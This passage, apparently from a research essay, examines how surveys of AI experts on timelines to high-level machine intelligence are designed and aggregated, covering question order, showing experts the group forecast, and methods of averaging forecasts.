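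Yarrow is right about the evidence. Under the "best match" rule, panelists know where to put a world with little progress, but they may still give that world too little weight. In another of O'Hagan's exercises, which also had a catch-all option, people divided the probability among ranges for the number of medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. When the lowest range was "less than 60", it received 7.7% on average. When he split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two ranges received a combined 10.4%. The sample was small, but the car experiment's result was in the same direction. LEAP could run the same test by showing a random half of the panel a fourth option, "little progress since 2025". If the combined share for the two lowest options rose well above 28%, that would show that the original list had made slow progress look less likely.

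The claim that the slow scenario is close to AGI is harder to defend, at least for software. The median expert in LEAP's eighth wave gave 2030 as the date for 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more, which is higher than the 50% in the slow scenario. But these forecasts came some months after the dispute began, and they don't show how the panel would have answered the original question if it had included a slower option.

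Yarrow also cited an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) at the same institute, in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Murphy considered this a problem of measuring very low probabilities, not of wording. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one such result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give extinction risks similar to or higher than those of other researchers. The experiment changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. It is also weak evidence about dates, because date forecasts usually rest on probabilities between 10% and 90%.

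Murphy wrote in the same discussion that LEAP includes experiments on wording and on the conditions in which people answer, and that the institute would share more about them later.

### How many respondents does an order test need?

The calculation here is original, but it uses the raw HLMI answers that AI Impacts published for 2023. In the fixed-probabilities form, the answers for a 50% chance were 7, 20 and 50 years at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles. The upper value is 2.5 times the median and the lower one is the median divided by 2.9. Since these ratios are similar, the answers are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and a bell curve fits them tolerably well. In a bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles each lie 1.036 standard deviations from the middle. The standard deviation of the logged answers is therefore

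*σ* = ln(50/7) / (2 × 1.036) ≈ 0.95.

Suppose that a different question order would move the typical answer from 20 years to 25. On the logarithmic scale this is a shift of *δ* = ln(25/20) ≈ 0.223. The usual formula for the number of respondents in each of two groups is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*² ≈ 285.

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is real. A survey of 340 people split into two groups of 170 would reliably detect only shifts of about one third or more, such as from 20 years to 27. It could easily miss a smaller order effect, so finding no significant difference would not show that question order has no effect.

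Some respondents answer "never", which AI Impacts enters as 100 million years. A few such answers can dominate an average, even on a logarithmic scale. Analysts could compare the ranks of the answers instead, but this would raise the required sample size to about 300 respondents per group.

ESPAI has enough respondents for this experiment. In 2023, about 850 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probabilities form, and splitting them into two equal groups could detect a shift from 20 years to 24. Testing each difference separately takes no more people in the experiment with eight versions than in a simple one, because every comparison is between one half of the sample and the other. Testing whether one difference depends on another takes about four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

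Testing whether the occupation questions explain much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL would be even easier because the gap is so large, although FAOL answers vary more, with a standard deviation of about 1.11 on the logarithmic scale. If the occupation questions caused half of the gap on that scale, moving them after the FAOL question would lower the typical FAOL answer from 70 years to about 37, and 50 respondents per group would be enough to detect the change. In the 2023 ESPAI, nearly 400 people answered the FAOL question in this form.

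## Should experts see the group's forecast before they give their own?

Another person's forecast can anchor an expert just as an earlier question can. Experts should therefore answer once before they see the group's forecast. In the strongest field experiment, people who could not see the group's forecast were less accurate individually, but the average of their answers was more accurate. Respondents can still learn from the group result, so survey designers may do well to show it afterwards and ask again, as long as they keep both sets of answers.

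### Why independent errors matter

Averaging forecasts reduces error because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose experts' errors center on zero and have a variance of *σ*², which is their average squared size. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) starts from a version of this result, that the average of independent, unbiased estimates varies less than the individual estimates typically do.

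AI researchers' errors are not independent. They read the same papers and follow the same news, and a breakthrough that nobody foresaw would make nearly all their forecasts too late. We can think of each error as the sum of a shared part, identical for everyone, and a private part. If *ρ* is the correlation between any two experts' errors, the shared part has a variance of *ρσ*² and the private part has a variance of (1 − *ρ*)*σ*². Averaging shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the average is

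*σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this comes to 0.307*σ*², only slightly better than the 0.333*σ*² for three independent experts. Recruiting more people barely helps, because ten of these correlated experts are as informative as 2.7 independent ones, 100 are as informative as 3.26, and no number of them could be more informative than 3.33.

The 0.3 correlation is only an illustration. To estimate the real one, researchers would need the experts' errors on many milestones with known dates. The formula also assumes that all experts are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated.

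Seeing the group's forecast before answering can make experts' errors more correlated. If the correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the variance of the average of 100 experts' forecasts would rise to 0.505*σ*², and its typical error would grow by 28%. But experts might also learn something from the group's forecast, which would shrink their individual errors and lower *σ*². A 39% fall in *σ*² would offset the higher correlation. Whether to show the group's forecast first depends largely on which effect is bigger.

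### What respondents can learn from the group

Seeing the group's forecast can help experts catch mistakes. A respondent who typed 200 years instead of 20, or who misread a question about running totals, might notice that her answer was far from everyone else's. One who had missed an important recent result might look for it. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* reviews work in which groups whose members learned from each other outperformed their best individuals working separately. It also cites evidence of harm, including a finding that people tend to change their predictions for the worse when they see how confident others are.

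Seeing the group's average forecast can make some experts more accurate without improving the average. If three experts forecast 10, 20 and 30 years for a milestone that will arrive in 15, their average is 20, which is five years too late. If each expert then moves halfway towards the average, the forecasts become 15, 20 and 25. The first and third experts are now five years closer to the truth, but the average is still 20. It would improve only if the third expert moved further than the first.

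The average would have improved to 16.7 if the third expert alone had moved, from 30 to 20, but worsened to 23.3 if the first alone had moved, from 10 to 20.

A short identity describes what happened. If *c* is the group's average, *z* is the truth and *f*ᵢ is each person's forecast, then

(*c* − *z*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *z*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *c*)².

The left side is the group's squared error. The right side is the individuals' average squared error minus their diversity, which is how widely their forecasts spread around the group's average. In the example, the equation is 25 = 91.7 − 66.7 before the experts revise their forecasts and 25 = 41.7 − 16.7 afterwards. The individuals' average squared error and their diversity both fell by 50, so the group's squared error stayed at 25.

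Convergence among experts' forecasts does not by itself show that the group's forecast has become more accurate. A survey can measure convergence as soon as the experts revise their forecasts, but nobody can measure the group's error until the milestone arrives.

### Two experiments on seeing other people's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found that when people learned about others' answers, their own answers converged but became little more accurate. The researchers seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in groups of 12. Each student answered six questions about geography and crime, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, five times in a row. Between rounds, students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's answers on another two, and no information about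 others' answers on the remaining two. The researchers varied which questions got which treatment. Students earned money for answers within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. Students who answered five times alone hardly changed their answers. As the groups converged, the correct answer tended to fall near the edge of their range or outside it, so anyone relying on that range would have been misled. The students who saw others' answers also became more confident but no more accurate.

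The students' first answers seemed to vary more on the questions where nobody else would see them, mainly those about crime. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expected the group to see their answers may have avoided extreme ones. The instructions had promised anonymity, so anonymity alone may not prevent this in surveys that collect a blind first answer.

Which group result people see also matters. The students saw the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses can dominate. Across all first answers, the mean for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometer, while the median was 130 and the truth was 184. The group's error fell slightly among students who saw the mean, but this was partly luck, because typical answers were too low on all six questions and the inflated mean pulled them up. Showing experts the mean year for an AI milestone would similarly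 pull most of their forecasts later, whether or not that made them more accurate.

When students guess at crime statistics, they have little private knowledge to lose by copying each other. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied people with more private knowledge. Their data come from Estimize, a website where finance professionals, students and others forecast companies' quarterly earnings. Users could open a page showing the current consensus and every individual forecast, and the site recorded who viewed it for more than five seconds.

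From 2012 to 2015, users who had looked at the page were more accurate by about 0.7 cents per share. Comparing each user's forecasts only with that user's other forecasts shrinks the advantage to less than 0.3 cents. For each of 2,127 earnings announcements, Da and Huang averaged the forecasts of users who had looked and, separately, of those who had not. The average from those who had not looked was more accurate 59% of the time. Users who had looked had smaller individual errors in 54% of cases, but their forecasts were less diverse in 59%, and the loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

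Da and Huang also estimated that users who had not looked at the page gave their own information, relative to the consensus, about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their individual forecasts most accurate. Looking reduced this to about 1.2 times, which made individual forecasts more accurate but the group's average less accurate. The average already includes the earlier forecasts, so a user who moves towards the consensus counts them a second time, and their errors persist.

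Users may have looked at the page only when they knew little about a company. To rule this out, Da and Huang ran an experiment with Estimize in 2015. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid the page from randomly chosen users until they had made a forecast. Da and Huang matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the page. The blind forecasts were less accurate individually, but their average was significantly more accurate.

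The site then showed the blind forecasters the page and let them revise. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the average of the blind answers was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten stocks, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. If we leave out the tie, chance alone would produce such a lopsided result about 4% of the time. The pilot is small, but it is the most relevant evidence on surveys that show experts the group's forecast and then publish only their final answers.

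In November 2015, Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users until they had made their own forecasts. Da and Huang report that the consensus became more accurate over the following year. It had already beaten Wall Street's consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, according to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019).

Copying the group's forecast might do less damage in an AI survey than on Estimize. An Estimize user may work for the company in question or shop there, and the consensus loses that knowledge if she copies. AI researchers may know about unpublished results from their own labs, but much of what they know about the field is public. But an AI researcher who copies a wrong date may not find out for decades, while earnings forecasters soon learn whether they were right.

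### When does influence help a group?

Other experiments have found that groups can benefit from influence, depending on who influences whom. Becker and colleagues (2017) studied this with people who exchanged estimates over networks. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) summarize that experiment and related theory in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, writing that a large group stays accurate only if no single member keeps much influence over the result. A survey that shows everyone the same median gives respondents roughly equal influence, unlike a meeting in which a famous professor speaks first.

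Almaatouq and colleagues argue that the shape of the first answers matters as well. In their model, the group's estimate after people influence each other is

*ω* · *a*₁ + (1 − *ω*) · *ā*,

where *ā* is the average of the first answers, *a*₁ is the first answer of one influential member, and *ω* is that member's extra influence. Anyone is equally likely to be the influential member. If the first answers cluster evenly around the truth, her extra influence only adds noise. But if they have a long right tail, a few huge answers can drag the average far from the truth, and a random member's answer may well be closer.

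To test the model, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments in which 2,885 people in 99 groups worked on 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether a right-skewed curve or a bell curve fitted the first answers better. The better the skewed curve fitted, the more likely a group was to improve after its members exchanged estimates (*p* < 0.001). Concentrated influence was associated with smaller errors on the skewed tasks and larger errors on the others. For the comparison of influence, the researchers assumed that people who interact end up with unequal influence, which is plausible, but they did not measure it directly.

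Forecasts of AI dates have a long right tail, so a few extreme answers can distort their average. Showing experts the group result can reduce this distortion, but analysts can also reduce it without influencing anyone, by taking the median year or by averaging probabilities, as ESPAI does. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so no single respondent can move an average of them very far. Almaatouq and colleagues measured the error of simple averages of people's estimates, so their findings may not apply to a survey that combines answers in either of these ways.

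In a mathematical model from *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the effect also depends on the group, because stronger influence generally helps groups whose average starts far from the truth and harms groups whose average starts close to it. Nobody knows which kind of group a panel of AI researchers is. Skew is easier to check because analysts can see it in the answers without knowing the truth. But the answers must come from before the experts influenced each other, which is another reason to collect blind forecasts.

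### Answering twice

Several methods ask experts to answer before they see the group's forecast, then let them revise. The oldest is Delphi, which researchers developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Experts answer separately, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's answers, and they answer again. In 1964, Gordon and Helmer used Delphi in a RAND study that asked experts for dates, including dates for automation. Almaatouq and colleagues class Delphi as a method in which participants influence each other relatively equally. In open discussion, talkative, persuasive or stubborn people can have more influence.

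*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used Delphi to decide which research questions about AI forecasting deserve priority. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part in the first round, and 12 of those completed the second. In a Delphi study of dates, losing a fifth of the panel between rounds could be misleading. If the people with unusual views left, the forecasts would move closer together even though nobody had changed their mind. To avoid this, analysts can compare the two rounds using only people who answered both.

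In the IDEA protocol, as Hanea and colleagues describe it, each expert researches the question and gives an anonymous estimate with a justification. Everyone then sees a plot of the group's estimates and the justifications. The group discusses the differences and considers why the opposite outcome might happen. Each expert then gives a second anonymous estimate. Analysts combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree on a number.

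Hanea and colleagues regard the second estimate as better than the first, because by then the experts have heard challenges from their peers and reviewed the evidence again. In the Estimize pilot, however, the first answers were better. Sharing reasons could explain the difference, because people can check whether an argument is right but can only copy or ignore a number given without one. This is only a guess, since the two groups forecast different things and neither study compared numbers alone with numbers plus reasons.

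How much a person changes their answer after seeing the group's may be informative, but researchers use this change in opposite ways. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that a biased group can cluster more tightly around the wrong value after people see each other's answers, and it proposes drawing on those who resist the group's influence. Hanea and colleagues test giving more weight to people who are open to changing their minds. Both approaches require the survey to keep each person's first answer.

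The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in four stages over four months in 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who took part discussed their forecasts in teams. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Superforecasters and experts still disagreed at the end. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems and learn a video game quickly. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other subject, although fewer than 60 people in total answered the question about this system.

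Months of discussion and a reward for persuading others did not produce agreement, but this does not show that the discussion failed. Both groups may have learned something that moved their forecasts in the same direction and left the gap between them unchanged. The final dates alone are not enough to tell whether this happened or whether either group became more accurate.

The institute also surveyed participants after the tournament, without rewards or teamwork. One question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, appeared both times. The experts' median was 19% in the tournament and 10% in the later survey. This fall could reflect a different set of people rather than a return to private opinions once the group was gone. In the later survey, 58 experts answered the question, but only ten of those who took that survey had also answered it in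 the tournament, where their median was 16.9%. ChatGPT's release around the time the survey began could also have affected the answers.

### What Metaculus shows its forecasters

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast future events and can revise their forecasts until a question closes. Only the earliest forecasters have to predict without seeing the community prediction, which Metaculus hides for a while after a question opens. According to its FAQ, the first few predictions might otherwise bias later ones. After that period, the site shows the prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, to everyone who has not hidden it in their settings.

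Someone who joins later will therefore usually see the group's forecast before making her own. Delphi and IDEA use the opposite order. The order matters most for long-running questions, such as when general AI will arrive, because most forecasters could have seen the median before they first answered. The published forecast also combines answers from people who had seen the group's forecast with answers from people who had not, and it gives more weight to the latest answers.

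Metaculus scores forecasters partly by comparing them with each other. This gives them some reason not to copy the median, because someone who always follows it will rarely stand out. There is also little sign of herding on its yes-or-no questions about events less than a year away. The middle half of forecasts spanned about 22 percentage points after four people had answered and 21 points after 32 had. That spread should have narrowed more if latecomers mostly copied the median. The median also kept moving, by an average of about 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd.

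A steady spread does not prove that people ignored the group, because latecomers could have moved partway towards the median and still differed from each other as much as early forecasters did. These were also short-term questions, on which people can look up fresh evidence, whereas someone forecasting general AI may have little to go on except other people's forecasts. To measure the effect directly, Metaculus would have to hide the community prediction from randomly chosen users, as Estimize did.

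### Can a repeated panel stay blind?

Survey organizers can hide the current group result from experts, but not the results they have already published. LEAP's panelists can read the reports on earlier waves. ESPAI's respondents answer only once, so there is no second round in which to show them the group result. But a researcher invited in December 2024 could easily have read that her colleagues expected high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

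Forecasters do use published forecasts. In the persuasion tournament, one team's written summary cited the 2059 date from ESPAI's 2022 edition and noted that Metaculus's date for general AI had recently moved 15 years earlier. On another question, the same team suggested deferring somewhat to well-known forecasters and to Metaculus, partly because of the site's record of accuracy. This was sensible, since other people's forecasts are evidence, but it means that readers who later compare the tournament with ESPAI and Metaculus are not comparing independent forecasts.

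This weakens a common argument for trusting the recent shift towards earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent approaches, and concludes that their moving in the same direction is stronger evidence, though it acknowledges that all three have significant limitations. But these methods share information. If three methods each had an error variance of *σ*² and their errors correlated at 0.7, the error variance of their average would be 0.8*σ*², so they would carry as much information as 1.25 independent methods. The real correlation is unknown, but agreement between methods that borrow from each other deserves less weight than agreement between independent ones.

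Published results could also distort trends within a single series. Suppose respondents give 30% of the weight to the last published date and 70% to their own opinion, and the typical private opinion moves from 2047 to 2037. The next survey would report 2040. If nobody's private opinion changed after that, the following survey would still report 2038, because the last published date would now be 2040. The series would understate the real change at first and then show a second change that didn't happen.

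Recruiting new people for each wave does not solve the problem, since they may have seen earlier results in the news. After respondents give their forecasts, researchers could at least ask what they remember of earlier results. Those who remember a date may give answers closer to it, but they may also follow the subject more closely and hold different opinions for that reason.

A more convincing test would show the previous wave's date to a randomly chosen half of the respondents before they answer. If both halves gave similar forecasts, either the date has little influence or most people already knew it. Asking everyone afterwards what they had known before the survey would help distinguish these explanations.

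A similar experiment could test what happens when respondents see the current group result. Everyone would first answer blind. A random third would then reconsider their answer without new information, another third would see the group's median, and the rest would see the median and other respondents' reasons. LEAP already collects written reasons from its panelists, which could be used for the third group. The group that only reconsiders is essential because people may change an answer just by thinking about it longer. Lorenz and colleagues included such a group for the same reason.

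Because each person gives two answers, analysts could measure how far each forecast moved instead of comparing different people. If people's two answers are usually close, this takes far fewer respondents than the tests of question order. Within days, the results would show how much seeing the group's forecast changes individual forecasts, and whether seeing reasons changes them more than seeing a number. To find out whether the revised dates are better, analysts would need to include milestones due within a year or two and score both answers when those dates arrive. Until then, they should publish the blind and revised forecasts separately and compare blind answers only with blind answers from other waves.

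## How should many experts' forecasts be averaged?

Analysts have to combine hundreds of cumulative probability curves from a survey into one. They can average the experts' probabilities, average their years or take the middle expert's value. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), this choice barely changes the year of 50% probability, but it substantially shifts the early and late ends of the forecast. Nobody has tested which method works best for AI dates, though theory and tests in other fields show how each can go wrong.

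### The main methods

An analyst can plot each expert's forecast as a curve on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. The analyst can then merge the curves vertically, by combining the experts' probabilities for each year, or horizontally, by combining the years at which they reach each probability.

ESPAI uses probability averaging, a vertical method in which the group's probability at year *t* is the mean of the *n* experts' probabilities, *F*₁(*t*) to *F*ₙ(*t*).

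Quantile averaging is horizontal. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the year by which expert *i* gives the milestone a probability of *p*, the arithmetic version is

*Q*(*p*) = [*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*p*)] / *n*,

and the geometric version is

*Q*(*p*) = [*Q*₁(*p*) × … × *Q*ₙ(*p*)]^(1/*n*).

Taking the geometric mean of the years is the same as averaging their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 40 years are equally far from 20, because each differs from it by a factor of two.

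Median aggregation takes the middle expert's value, and analysts can apply it in either direction. One more vertical method works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 80% is odds of 4. The geometric mean of odds is

*o*(*t*) = [*o*₁(*t*) × … × *o*ₙ(*t*)]^(1/*n*), where *o*ᵢ(*t*) = *F*ᵢ(*t*) / [1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*)],

and the group's probability is then *o*(*t*) / [1 + *o*(*t*)].

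All of these formulas give every expert the same weight. Giving more weight to more accurate experts would require track records, which nobody in a survey about HLMI has. Even when forecasters do have track records, simple averages are hard to beat, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research.

### Two experts, four answers

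Suppose expert A thinks a milestone is about 10 years away and expert B thinks it is about 40 years away. Each has a lognormal forecast, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Their medians are 10 and 40 years, and both bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.8. The methods then give these dates, in years from now:

| | 10% probability | 50% probability | 90% probability |
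|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Expert B | 14 | 40 | 112 |
| Probability averaging | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Arithmetic quantile averaging | 9 | 25 | 70 |
| Geometric quantile averaging | 7 | 20 | 56 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 | 20 | 52 |

Averaging the probabilities gives the widest range. At year 5, A's probability is 19% and B's is less than 0.5%, so the group's 10% comes almost entirely from A, the optimist. The group reaches 90% at year 80, when A is nearly certain and B's probability is 81%, so the remaining 10% comes almost entirely from B, the pessimist. The group's 90% date is 16 times as far away as its 10% date, compared with 8 times for each expert alone.

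Quantile averaging takes the mean of A's and B's early dates and the mean of their late dates, so the 90% date stays 8 times as far away as the 10% date. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that when everyone's curve is a shifted or stretched copy of the same shape, quantile averaging produces another copy of that shape. Here the result is a lognormal curve with the same spread as A's and B's and a median between theirs.

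The arithmetic mean puts that median at 25 years, halfway between 10 and 40. The geometric mean puts it at 20 years, which is twice A's date and half of B's. The gap widens further out because B's late dates are so large. For example, the arithmetic mean of 28 and 112 years is 70, while the geometric mean is 56. Averaging probabilities also gives a median of 20 years, because A's probability at that point is as far above 50% as B's is below it. By year 25, the average probability has reached 58%.

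Arithmetic quantile averaging and probability averaging give different medians but the same mean, about 34 years in this example. Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that the two means are equal for any set of experts. The spread around the mean differs, with a standard deviation here of 43 years under probability averaging and 33 under arithmetic quantile averaging. Geometric quantile averaging also lowers the mean, to about 28 years.

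A narrower forecast can be worse. If one expert is confident the milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is just as confident it will arrive between 2058 and 2062, quantile averaging would predict 2043 to 2047, a period that both experts all but rule out. Probability averaging would put half the probability on each expert's range. The compromise makes sense if the experts are making random errors about the same evidence. But if they disagree about whether today's methods are enough to reach the milestone, one of them is probably roughly right, and the compromise fits neither view.

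### Why the median is the same in both directions

Averaging experts' probabilities for each year can give a different curve from averaging their years for each probability, but taking the median gives the same curve either way. With an odd number of experts, such as 101, and for any year *t* and probability *p*, the median probability at year *t* is at least *p* exactly when 51 or more experts give at least *p* by that year. These are the same experts whose curves reach *p* by year *t*, so the median year for *p* is *t* or earlier.

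With an even number of experts, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, so one must again choose between averaging probabilities and averaging years. With only A and B, taking the median would be identical to plain averaging. In a survey of hundreds, the two middle values are so close that the choice hardly matters.

Tom Adamczewski, who wrote the reanalysis of ESPAI for AI Impacts, suspected that this was a theorem but had not found a proof. Hora and colleagues had shown it in 2013, according to Taylor and Meng's *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023).

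Extreme answers have little effect on the median. If a third expert, C, has a curve of the same shape and a median of 100 years, the middle curve is B's at every point. It would still be B's if C's median were 1,000 years. Under arithmetic quantile averaging, raising C's median from 100 years to 1,000 would move the group's median from 50 years to 350.

But the median can also be a poor summary because it ignores how far away the other answers are. If 51 experts give a probability near 0% and 50 give one near 100%, the median is near 0%. If one person changes sides, the median jumps to near 100%, while the average moves by only about one percentage point. Real answers can be nearly this divided. Adamczewski found that in the fitted curves for the full automation of labor (FAOL), the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%.

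### Is the averaged forecast too wide?

The main theoretical objection to averaging probabilities is that the average of good forecasts is underconfident. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. Suppose a milestone has an even chance of arriving by 2035, and two experts each have an independent clue that points the right way 80% of the time. Each will say 80% or 20%, depending on the clue, and each is calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is 80%, but the milestone arrives 94% of the time because two clues are stronger evidence than one.

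Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that if calibrated forecasts differ, a weighted average of their probabilities is not calibrated. Taylor and Meng explain that this makes the average of whole probability curves too wide. Lichtendahl and colleagues proposed averaging quantiles instead and supported this with data from surveys of professional economic forecasters.

This argument assumes that the experts are calibrated. People usually give ranges that are too narrow, and quantile averaging makes the group's range too narrow as well. Taylor and Meng report that Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment, and his coauthors advise against the method for this reason. Probability averaging partly corrects for overconfidence, because disagreement between the experts widens the combined range.

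A small model shows when each method is right. Suppose that, on the logarithmic scale, each expert's median date misses the truth with a variance of *σ*², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. Each expert states a spread with a variance of *s*². A calibrated expert has *s* = *σ*, and an overconfident one has a smaller *s*. For a large group, the variances are as follows:

- The group's middle date misses the truth with a variance of *ρσ*².
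- Geometric quantile averaging gives a forecast with a variance of *s*².
- Probability averaging gives a forecast with a variance of about *s*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*².

The forecast has the right width when its variance matches the first one. With *σ* = 0.8, the standard deviations work out like this:

| Stated spread | Correlation of errors | Actual error of the group | Quantile averaging | Probability averaging |
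|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (calibrated) | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 (overconfident) | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 (calibrated) | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 (overconfident) | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

With calibrated experts, both methods give ranges that are too wide, and probability averaging is worse. It is still worse in the second row, where the experts are only overconfident. Quantile averaging comes out nearly right there because the overconfidence happens to cancel the benefit of combining the experts. Probability averaging is better only in the last row, where the experts are overconfident and also tend to be wrong together, though its range is still too narrow.

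AI researchers may well belong in the last row, because they share much of their information. That would favor ESPAI's choice to average probabilities, but nobody has measured how correlated or how overconfident their long-range forecasts of AI dates are.

### What tests in other fields found

The tests that Taylor and Meng review had mixed results. Two studies of electricity prices found probability averaging more accurate, while a third found that quantile averaging was better and that probability averaging gave ranges that were too wide. The two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights. A study of quarterly growth and inflation that weighted forecasts by past performance found quantile averaging better.

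The most relevant results come from Cooke and others, who found probability averaging noticeably more accurate than quantile averaging in data from many studies where experts judged uncertain quantities. Electricity and wave forecasts usually come from statistical models, which may not produce narrow ranges as people tend to. However, the professional forecasters studied by Lichtendahl and colleagues were also people, and quantile averaging did well for them. They forecast the economy regularly and soon learn how accurate they were, which could make them better calibrated than experts answering unfamiliar questions, whereas AI researchers forecasting HLMI get no such feedback.

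There is also little consensus on whether the mean or the median is more accurate for single-number forecasts, according to Wang and colleagues. The statistician Francis Galton recommended the median in 1907, after the middle one of 787 guesses at an ox's weight came within nine pounds of the truth. Some later studies supported the mean, and one found no significant difference. A compromise is to drop the most extreme forecasts, or move them closer to the rest, before averaging. This seems to work well when forecasters disagree widely.

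### Averaging at an angle

Neither quantile averaging nor probability averaging is always better, so Taylor and Meng suggest averaging along a sloping line. A straight line falling from left to right across the chart crosses each expert's curve at one point. Averaging the years and the probabilities of these points gives one point on the group's curve, and sliding the line sideways gives the others. A horizontal line (0°) gives quantile averaging, and a vertical line (90°) gives probability averaging.

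The mean date is the same at every angle. Averaging along any sloping line gives a narrower forecast than probability averaging and, under certain assumptions, a wider one than quantile averaging. Taylor and Meng illustrate this with two bell curves whose centers are three standard deviations apart. Probability averaging produces a forecast with two peaks, while quantile averaging produces one with a single peak in the middle. The second peak appears only when the angle exceeds about 85°.

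The angle has no meaning without a scale. A 45° line falls from 100% to 0% over one year if the chart measures time in years, but over a hundred years if it measures time in centuries. The one-year line is almost vertical compared with AI forecasts that span decades. Taylor and Meng avoid this problem by testing every whole number of degrees on past data, such as weekly Covid deaths, for which new forecasts and outcomes arrive constantly. HLMI has no past outcomes, so an analyst would have to pick an angle by judgment or use one fitted to AI milestones whose outcomes are already known.

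### Protecting against the worst case

Song, Wang and Kong (*Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, 2026) study how to combine forecasts when the analyst knows nothing about how the experts' information overlaps. They compare each rule with an ideal analyst who knows everything the experts know, and choose the rule whose worst possible shortfall is smallest. This rule produces a single best guess, not a curve, and applies only to quantities with a known minimum and maximum.

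For medians, the best rule starts at the midpoint of the possible range and moves 1/*n* of the way towards the average of the *n* experts' medians. If A and B's milestone had to arrive within 100 years, the midpoint would be 50 years. Their medians average 25 years, so the rule would give 37.5. With 100 experts whose medians also averaged 25 years, it would give 49.75, so their forecasts would barely move the result from the midpoint.

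This caution comes from the worst cases the rule has to allow for. A median hides how confident an expert is. On a yes-or-no question, experts who are 60% and 90% sure of "yes" both have a median of "yes". The rule does exclude cases in which clues are useless separately but decisive together. Without that exclusion, no rule could guarantee a better result than always guessing the midpoint.

Intervals do even worse when they are wide. With two or more experts, the average midpoint of their 80% ranges gets no weight. ESPAI's 10% and 90% questions produce such a range. According to the theory, the most useful range to ask for would cover about 37% of the probability with two experts and about 6% with 100.

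These results don't give analysts of AI surveys much practical help. A date has no natural maximum, so analysts have to choose one, and the answer depends heavily on their choice. If the maximum for A and B's milestone were 200 years instead of 100, the rule would give 62.5 years, later than either expert's median. Song and colleagues also use squared error in years and assume that experts are rational and truthful. The theory is more useful as a warning that a few points from each expert's curve can leave out information an analyst would need.

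### What changes in ESPAI

The reanalysis by AI Impacts shows how much the method matters with real AI forecasts. Adamczewski changed two main things. He merged the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and he replaced probability averaging with the median. (He also used more flexible curves, which made little difference.) His results for the 2023 edition, next to the earlier ones, are these:

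| Forecast | 20% probability | 50% probability | 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, probability averaging | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, probability averaging | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues give 2116, not 2110, as the 50% year for FAOL.)

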